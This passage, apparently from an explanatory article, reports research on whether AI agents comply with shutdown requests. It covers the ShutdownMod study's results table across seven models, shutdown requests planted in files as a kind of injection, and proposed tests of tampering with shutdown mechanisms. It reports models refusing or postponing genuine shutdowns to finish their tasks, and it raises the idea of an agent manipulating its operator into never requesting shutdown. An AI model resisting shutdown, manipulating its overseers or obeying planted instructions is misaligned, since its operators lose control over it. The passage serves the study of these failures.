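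A member of the team replied that a model may avoid shutdown either because shutdown would interrupt its assigned task or because training has made it preserve itself in general. The first tendency alone could explain the experiment's results. The commenter answered that no separate general tendency is needed, because a model that thinks harder will apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task, so the two sides agree on more than this suggests. That drive is enough to cause incidental damage. An instruction to comply with shutdown wouldn't prevent such damage, because it can happen before anyone requests a shutdown.

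### Seven models and a signature check

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested newer models in more varied settings. They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work and inserted a request to shut down. The model under test could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The signature shows whether the request comes from the authorised operator, much like the signed permission messages in Holtman's design.

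The recordings came from three sets of programming work: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' conversations with coding assistants). Testing seven models on 50 recordings from each set, with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, gave 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

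Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any way to check who had sent the request. In a further test, they planted shutdown requests in files and data that the models read while working. A model should ignore these, because anyone could have written them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
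|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to check whether a shutdown request was genuine, those that most often obeyed genuine requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with planted ones. Fable 5 rarely obeyed planted requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check, it obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench. Low compliance may therefore reflect reasonable suspicion, and a shutdown chain needs some way for the AI to recognise its operators.

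Suspicion doesn't explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, though these cases made up less than 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests. In some of them, the model gave priority to the task or to finishing work that was nearly done. About 18 per cent of the SWE-chat failures were responses that agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing, which makes resistance look slightly more common than it was.

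The reason given in the request also affected how often models complied. They complied most often when the reason was that the task had been cancelled, which leaves nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, they complied least often when the reason was that they had nearly used up their computing budget. Some treated this as a deadline and worked faster, even though the request was to stop at once.

Models may behave better if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each conversation was to be a test. The average estimate for SWE-chat rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the conversation included the shutdown exchange, while both benchmarks stayed above 0.9 throughout. A shutdown request is therefore a sign of a test, although the same two models gave real conversations an average of 0.81.

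### Measuring care for the chain

In all these experiments, somebody announces a shutdown and the researchers record the response. An AI that had followed plan C would never reach that point. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, because an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant. Their benchmark tests also block the commands a model proposes after the shutdown request, so the tests can't show how those commands would have affected the means of shutdown.

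For future work, they suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the environment where the agent works, to see whether it tampers with the mechanism. The same setup could test whether the agent damages the mechanism as a side effect of other work. The agent would get an ordinary job, such as freeing disk space, where the quickest method also deletes a file that the shutdown mechanism needs. The instructions wouldn't mention shutdown, but the agent could easily find out what the file was for. In a matched version, deleting the file would be equally useful, but the file would have nothing to do with shutdown.

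If the agent spared the shutdown file more often than the other file, that would be evidence of a preservation incentive. Researchers could also estimate the incentive's size by changing how much work the shortcut saved. They would need to confirm that the agent knew what the shutdown file did, because an agent that damages the mechanism through ignorance needs different training from one that knows and doesn't care.

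To test whether an agent repairs its shutdown mechanism, researchers could leave a broken one where the agent would come across it during other work, and record whether it fixed the fault, reported it or carried on. Reporting would often be better than fixing, since the operators may have disconnected the mechanism to service it. The test should include some mechanisms that people have switched off on purpose, with a note explaining why, so that an agent can't pass by reconnecting everything it finds.
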